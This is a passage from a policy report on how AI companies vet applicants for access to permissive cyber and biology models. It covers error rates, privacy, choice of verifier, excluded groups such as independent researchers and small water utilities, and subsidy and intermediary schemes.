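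The results also depend heavily on how many applicants are malicious. If ten of the 100,000 were, a single check would refuse about 555 honest people for each malicious one it stopped. If 1,000 were, it would refuse between five and six. A company rarely knows how many of its applicants are malicious, because the attackers it fails to catch look like ordinary customers. The 5% rate at which honest applicants are refused is also an average, and some groups may face a much higher rate.

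Attackers can also try again under new identities. Someone with a 10% chance of passing each time has a better than even chance of getting in within seven attempts. The company can compare each new applicant's face with those of earlier applicants. Temoshok and colleagues allow such searches to produce a false match up to once in 1,000 times, which could mean about 100 false matches among 100,000 applicants, so they require a person to review the match before the checker turns anyone away.

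### Monitoring and privacy

Monitoring may help the company catch malicious users it has admitted, but it also produces false alarms. If the 94,905 honest users who passed the single check each send ten requests a week, and software wrongly flags one request in 1,000, reviewers will receive about 950 false alarms a week. They may dismiss alerts too quickly or suspend people whose work they do not understand.

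Banks' experience suggests that such records can help investigators. More than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies used banks' reports to find new suspects or expand investigations between 2015 and 2018, according to GAO's *Fighting Money Laundering with the Bank Secrecy Act*. This figure doesn't measure how much crime the reports prevented. Monitoring an AI service may also be harder, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that slow, careful misuse would be difficult to detect.

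The records are a risk to defenders, because a thief who copied them could learn how to break into the servers of hundreds of hospitals. Some defenders cannot accept this even if they trust the company. A testing firm may have promised its client that no outsider will see the results. A foreign government's response team may not want an American company to hold a list of its country's weaknesses, because US authorities might be able to demand it. These defenders may have to use a weaker model that they can run themselves, even if they would pass every other check.

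The company can reduce the risk by keeping only flagged requests, deleting records after a fixed period, or letting customers store them, but each option makes misuse harder to investigate. If the company deletes everything the software does not flag, it cannot later look for a pattern the software missed. Records stored by customers are of little use against a dishonest customer who can alter them.

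Identity checks raise a similar problem because someone must hold passport details and perhaps face scans. The standard by Temoshok and colleagues limits the checker to the personal information it needs and requires it to tell applicants what it will keep. It also allows a separate identity service to check applicants and confirm the result to the AI company, so the company does not need a copy of the passport and the service does not need to see what the user asks the model. A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym could find this easier to accept, although a court could still order both organisations to hand over what they hold.

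### Who should do the checking

An AI company can see what a user asks its model but usually knows little about her working life, while her employer knows about her working life but usually can't see what she asks. Non-profit organisations and governments have other advantages, and none of the four is ideal for every part of verification.

| Verifier | Knowledge of the applicant | Conflict of interest | Liability | Appeal |
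|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Sees requests, knows little else | Wants customers, fears scandal | May pass the cost of misuse to customers by contract | Usually to the same company |
| Employer or university | Knows her work and colleagues | Wants access for its own staff | May lose access for everyone | Internal, with little for outsiders |
| Non-profit | Expert reviewers, but only the evidence she sends | May depend on an interested funder | Probably has little money to pay for harm | Can offer one, as IBBIS does |
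| Government | Criminal and security records, mostly on its own residents | May favour national interests over foreign defenders | Often hard to sue | Law can guarantee one, but it may be slow |

Basic checks are cheap for a large company. Banks in one study spent an average of $15 on checks for each new account, with a range of $5 to $44 (ABA Banking Journal, 2020). At the average price, checking 100,000 applicants would cost $1.5 million. Confirming a research grant or a testing contract would presumably cost more than these routine checks.

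Small organisations would find verifying applicants harder. GAO found that complying with the main US law against money laundering cost each of the three smallest banks it studied about 2% of operating expenses, but cost each of the three largest less than 1%. A university team that hosts one biological tool would probably bear a heavier burden than Google or OpenAI, which strengthens the case for the shared platforms that Carter and Butchello propose.

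Penalizing verifiers for mistakes should encourage care, but it can also encourage needless refusals. US banks face penalties for handling criminal money. In a survey described in GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), 40 of 86 banks with money-transfer companies as customers had closed at least one of these companies' accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Some customers had not supplied the information the bank wanted, and others were unprofitable once the bank counted the cost of checking them. Charities that send money to high-risk countries have also reported closed accounts and delayed transfers, and banks told GAO that the cost of checks was one reason.

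Universities have a similar incentive to refuse outside researchers who ask for sponsorship. Holding sponsors responsible only for careless checks, not for every crime a researcher later commits, would weaken this incentive, but someone would have to define a careful check in advance.

Feldman and colleagues would divide the vetting between institutions and the companies hosting the tools, and the government could also vet individuals for the riskiest models. This seems sensible because it gives most decisions to whoever can see the relevant evidence and limits the government's slower checks to cases where wrongly admitting someone could do the most harm.

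However, they leave deadlines and appeals to whoever runs each scheme, and dividing the work complicates appeals. A university might tell a scientist that the company refused her, while the company says the university did not support her strongly enough. The identity standard requires checkers to provide a process for resolving complaints that is easy to find and use, and to assess whether it works. An access scheme could adopt the same rule and name one body to hear appeals about the whole decision. A non-profit could do this for several companies, provided its funding did not depend on agreeing with them.

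## Who falls outside, and what has been tried to admit them

An appeal helps only people who applied and were refused. Many legitimate users never get that far, and others pass the checks but receive less access than their work requires. The earlier cases include six ways of being left out, and each needs a different remedy.

| How someone ends up outside | Earlier case | What might help |
|---|---|---|
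| A rule bars them | An Iranian researcher on a work visa cannot handle anthrax in a US laboratory | An exception, or a different rule |
| They lack the evidence | The virologist in Hanoi has no institutional email address | Other evidence, or someone to vouch for them |
| They cannot pay or comply | A firm with six employees faces much the same facility-clearance rules as a large defence company | A subsidy, or another organisation to take on the duties |
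| They get a weaker tier | Anthropic lets a bug bounty hunter apply only for its lowest tier | Higher tiers for individuals |
| They lose access later | OpenAI's August fault removed a researcher's models without warning | Notice, and a quick review by a person |
| They never apply | The camera company in Ohio could hire a French technician to avoid applying for a Chinese researcher's licence | Outreach, or a vetted organisation that does the work for them |

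Most of these people would not appear in a company's record of refusals, but other sources give some idea of how many there are and whom they protect.

### Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) lists who has received credit for finding software flaws, using software makers' acknowledgements, bug bounty records and open-source projects. It counts 41,299 finders, 96% of them individuals. But many of these individuals work for security companies or the software's maker, and the study could not identify the finders of another 47,630 flaws. The counts therefore don't show what share of flaws independent researchers find.

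Of the 18,650 finders credited before Project Glasswing began, only 14.9% had recently reported a flaw in a product made by one of the project's companies, which suggests that most researchers look elsewhere. Glasswing members can examine other people's software too, but they have the most reason to start with their own.

Independent work often pays badly. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* puts the average bounty at $1,090 and the total at $81 million for the year to June 2025. At that rate, a researcher would need about 46 bounties to earn $50,000 before tax. Few people in that position could pay for the managed devices and certificates that the higher access tiers require.

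It is hard to say how much protection would be lost without them. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found that one bounty programme attracted top researchers and valuable reports, but did not establish whether the company's own staff and tools would have found the same bugs.

Even a good record can be hard to prove. Anthropic accepts a credit in the public CVE list as evidence of a testing firm's skill. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 500 flaws with CVE entries and warned that expecting a working attack or a detailed description may burden people with few resources. A two-person firm might therefore need a permissive model to write the demonstration before it has the credit that would qualify it for access to one.

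The disadvantage of being in a weaker tier also changes with each release. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on OpenAI's test of exploiting known flaws, against 32.1% for its predecessor, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. By default, API requests to the model must come from approved networks, which suits an office better than a freelancer who works at home and at clients' sites.

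Volunteers maintain software that many companies depend on, but they may hear about flaws late, as OpenBSD did with Meltdown. Even if a company offers them a better model free, those with day jobs may not have time to use it.

Some funders pay for that time. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has invested €37.3 million in open-source projects, according to Biometric Update's *Germany launches program to bring open source maintainers into standards bodies*. In June 2026 the Internet Society Foundation (2026) offered non-profits worldwide at least $3.5 million in about 15 two-year grants for cybersecurity work, including the upkeep of critical infrastructure. Each recipient would get roughly $117,000 a year, which could pay for someone to fix flaws, but so few grants would reach very few projects.

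### Foreign scientists

More than half of postdoctoral researchers in science, engineering and health at US institutions hold temporary visas, according to National Science Foundation surveys. They often do a laboratory's daily work, so a rule that admits only the professor could leave no one to run the experiment.

Most of the nationality rules described earlier bar only some foreign nationals, but the June order on Claude covered nearly all of them until Commerce exempted the staff of listed organisations.

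Approving the employer can therefore solve the problem for foreign staff who already work there, if the law allows it. OpenAI lets organisations approved for GPT-Rosalind decide which staff need the model, so a scientist's visa need not determine her access. This does not help the virologist in Hanoi, because her employer is the part of her application that a company would find hardest to check.

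### Small water utilities

Hill (2026) told the US House of Representatives that about 91% of the country's roughly 50,000 community drinking-water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* uses a broader count of 156,000 public water systems, which includes places such as schools and campsites with their own supply. More than 97% of the 156,000 serve fewer than 10,000 customers.

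A small utility typically has one to three technical employees, who do several jobs and rely heavily on contractors, according to Philip Stupak of ISC2, an association for security professionals, in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). Chelsie Johnson, who is responsible for the water of about 1,500 people in Wilder, Idaho, told Cybersecurity Dive that her focus is on "keeping the water running through town and the toilets flushing".

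Attackers have already reached utilities like hers. Intruders hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in late July 2026, and about 12 states then reported similar activity, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026). Officials suspected Iran but had not confirmed its involvement. By October the count had passed 100 systems.

OpenAI would probably approve many of these utilities, because a public water system is easy to identify and has an obvious need. But an employee has to know the programme exists, apply, and understand the model's answers, and that same employee may also have to repair pumps.

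### Public bodies in poorer countries

National cyber agencies can get access more easily if an American company already knows and trusts them. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, ENISA, Ukraine's digital ministry, and agencies in France, Germany and Poland as users of its cyber models. Because the announcement is about allies, the list is not evidence that OpenAI has refused anyone else. Still, a response team in a poorer country may have no comparable partner to introduce it.

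International bodies could vouch for applicants. WHO already works with a network of flu laboratories and could confirm that a laboratory in that network is genuine. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams requires existing members to sponsor new ones. An AI company could accept confirmation from either body as part of an application.

That would show whether a team is what it claims to be, but not how its government will use what the team learns. The same ministry might run the response team that protects hospitals and a unit that spies on journalists. WHO and the association could hardly promise that the team will never tell the unit about a flaw.

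### Unequal refusals behind one average

Suppose 99,900 honest people apply for access, 9,900 of them without a recognised institution. The company refuses 2% of the affiliated applicants and 30% of the others. If everyone it refuses appeals, and the reviewers make independent mistakes at the same rates, the results are as follows.

| | Affiliated | Unaffiliated | All honest applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
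| Applicants | 90,000 | 9,900 | 99,900 |
| Refused at first | 1,800 | 2,970 | 4,770 |
| Still refused after an appeal | 36 | 891 | 927 |

Unaffiliated people are a tenth of the applicants but account for 62% of the refusals, and the company could still truthfully report an average error rate of 4.8%.

The appeal cuts total refusals by four-fifths and helps both groups. But it raises unaffiliated applicants' share of the remaining refusals to 96%, because reviewers still prefer evidence that these applicants don't have. Reviewers would need to accept different evidence, such as a call with a past client, to narrow the gap.

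A company could find such a gap by recording refusals separately for independent applicants, small organisations and each country. It would then need to do a more thorough check on a sample of the applicants it refused, since a higher refusal rate could also mean that a group contains more attackers.

Deadlines matter most when someone needs access during an attack, but the delays in US export licensing and Anthropic's Red Team reviews suggest that a deadline alone may change little. A better rule would also specify what happens when the reviewer is late. For example, Anthropic lets people use a lower tier while they wait. Leaving someone's existing access in place during a review is riskier, because the account might have been stolen.

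### Vouching and portable credentials

There is some evidence that small organisations respond to associations they know. The Cyber Readiness Institute, a non-profit, offered water utilities free security training in a pilot that Microsoft sponsored. Its staff called more than 1,000 utilities, but only a handful started the course as a result. Over half of the utilities recruited through associations finished it, compared with a third of those recruited in other ways. The associations may have approached members they knew had time for the course, so their recommendation may explain only part of the difference.

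DEF CON Franklin sends volunteer security experts to water utilities. Utility staff were similarly wary of strangers offering free help until the National Rural Water Association recommended the project.

In both cases the association vouched for the helpers, but an AI company needs someone to vouch for the utility. The rural association seems well placed to do this, since its state affiliates serve more than 31,000 utilities and could confirm who runs each one. No trial has shown how often it would make mistakes.

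Independent researchers have no equally obvious sponsor. A professional body could check their work and references, but it would probably know its own members best and might charge them a fee. Someone would also have to decide what the body owes if a member it recommended attacks a hospital.

A portable credential would let providers share the work of checking applicants. A researcher could pass one thorough review and show the result to OpenAI, Anthropic and a company that hosts biological tools, instead of sending each the same documents. The credential might record, for example, that a known body had confirmed her identity and spoken to three past clients. No such credential seems to be in general use for access to AI models, so there is no record of whether it works.

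Having one body vet researchers for every company would help people whose evidence is tedious to present more than people who have little evidence. It could also make a wrong decision harder to escape, because the decision would apply at every company. Approval could not override a licence requirement or qualify a virologist for work on power grids, so each company would still have to check the law and the applicant's need.

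### OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy

OpenAI announced its programme for essential services on 3 September 2026. It gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits, open-source maintainers and others with few security resources. It started in the United States, with partner countries to follow. The programme's funding covers access to Daybreak, training and technical support, and OpenAI wanted recipients to use the money within six months.

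Help Net Security points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. A utility can use it to have a model examine old code, but not to hire an engineer or replace a controller that is too old to repair. A week later OpenAI offered US federal, state, local and tribal governments free licences and half-price usage, as described in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. Both offers should help a city that has security staff but a tight budget.

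Small utilities may gain much less. The Cyber Readiness Institute counts 113 that expressed interest in its free course, of which 72 began and 43 finished. Most took much longer than the intended six weeks. When the institute asked participants what might stop them acting on the training, 26 mentioned a lack of security staff and 24 a lack of money. These answers came mainly from people who had finished, so the others may have been even busier.

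Free offers can also cost money to use. DEF CON Franklin reviewed the free services that security companies offer water utilities and found most of them useless because they required an expensive device or a consultant to interpret the results. The project's founder, Jake Braun, called them "free like a puppy". OpenAI's credits could have the same drawback if a utility has to pay someone to fix the flaws it finds.

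OpenAI has tried to address this by training public-sector defenders with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of state and local bodies. OpenAI hasn't said how many people are in the first group of trainees. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that many operators also need more workers who understand the physical equipment, and a short course on using a model will not produce them.

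By late November OpenAI had not reported how many small organisations had used the subsidy or what they had fixed. The six months end in early March 2027, and a town that relies on the model by then may have to find the money itself or stop using it.

### Organisations that do the work for others

A vetted organisation can apply for access and use the model on a utility's behalf. DEF CON Franklin tried this approach with volunteers instead of a model. It recruited nearly 450, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *Water Watch Center launches to defend rural utilities from cyberattacks* (2026), but had placed only 27, at 21 utilities, by Cybersecurity Dive's count. It was still working with six of those utilities. The numbers are low partly because the project deliberately stayed small and most visits were meant to end once a particular problem was solved. But some utilities dropped out because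 lead pipes and other duties took up their time.

In August 2026 Franklin and the rural association therefore opened the Water Watch Center. It pays security companies to monitor utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, initially with five suppliers, so the utilities don't need their own analysts (Cybersecurity Dive, at the launch). By November the center was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*), and more than 100 systems had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That is rapid growth, but a tiny share of the roughly 45,000 small systems. Neither report measures how many attacks the monitoring has stopped.

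Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026) announced a similar scheme in October, with free software, equipment, installation and training for up to 500 water, power and gas utilities. They estimate that more than 50,000 organisations meet its revenue limit, so the first phase can reach about 1% of them. The initial $10 million comes to $20,000 per utility. At that rate, helping all 50,000 would cost $1 billion, as much as OpenAI's whole programme, and would still require finding enough people to install the equipment.

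Public agencies can help more people by examining software that many people use. ENISA and the EU's own response team, CERT-EU, used several AI models to review 27 software projects for flaws. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment, then confirmed that the company's fixes stopped the attacks the team had seen. MikroTik customers in countries without access to the models can install these fixes.

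This is the best evidence for any of the remedies because it includes confirmed flaws and working repairs. However, OpenAI chose the examples, and they do not show how much the agencies would have found without the models.

An intermediary also has its own interests and limits. A thief who gets into a monitoring company may learn about hundreds of utilities at once. An intermediary's customers get only the help it decides to offer, so the hospital analyst might get a report on common weaknesses when she needs to know about one odd setting on the records server. The Polish agency would presumably put a flaw in Polish networks ahead of one that matters only in Vietnam. None of these arrangements gives an independent researcher access for her own work.

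### The case for admitting fewer

Some exclusions are deliberate and sensible. A government has good reason to keep pathogen research away from a state it believes is making biological weapons, and an AI company need not give its best attack tools to everyone curious about them. A refusal is much harder to defend when it results from a missing email address or a form nobody had time to complete.

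Admitting more organisations also raises the chance of a leak. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking, as in the Meltdown example, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Project Glasswing had roughly 50 organisations before June and 200 after. The comparison somewhat overstates the risk of AI access, because an AI company can at least close a stolen account.

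Microsoft's early-warning programme is based on the argument that a few large companies can protect many people, which partly holds for utilities too. OpenAI says that utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia attended a meeting in September and together serve more than half the US population. A programme that reached only these utilities would cover most people, even though it would miss most water systems.

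There may also be little benefit in finding flaws faster than people can fix them. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 had led to published CVE entries by the time of a study covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Some of the rest may be minor, duplicates or waiting for a fix, so the number fixed could be much higher than 126. But giving the model to another thousand people who look for flaws might mainly add to the backlog of unfixed ones, which is a reason to favour applicants who write and install fixes, including volunteer maintainers.

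The argument for large defenders is weakest where the danger comes from how a particular system is set up. The Cyber Readiness Institute lists outdated software, poor passwords and control systems open to the internet among the reasons water utilities are easy targets. Microsoft can fix a flaw in Windows but not a poor password on a pump controller in Idaho. Attackers can also choose a small utility because of what depends on it. Stupak warned that rural water districts may supply the data centres that run AI.

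But Johnson doesn't need GPT-6 Cyber to change that password. DEF CON Franklin's volunteers helped utilities change default passwords, add login checks and write plans for responding to an attack. None of this requires a dangerous capability. Limiting the most permissive models to relatively few users would do Wilder little harm, provided that somebody with the time and skill still came to help.

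A researcher who studies the controller itself loses more. If its maker is small and outside every programme, she may be the only person looking for the flaw that affects a thousand towns, and she may need exactly the help she cannot get on the lower tier to prove that the flaw matters.
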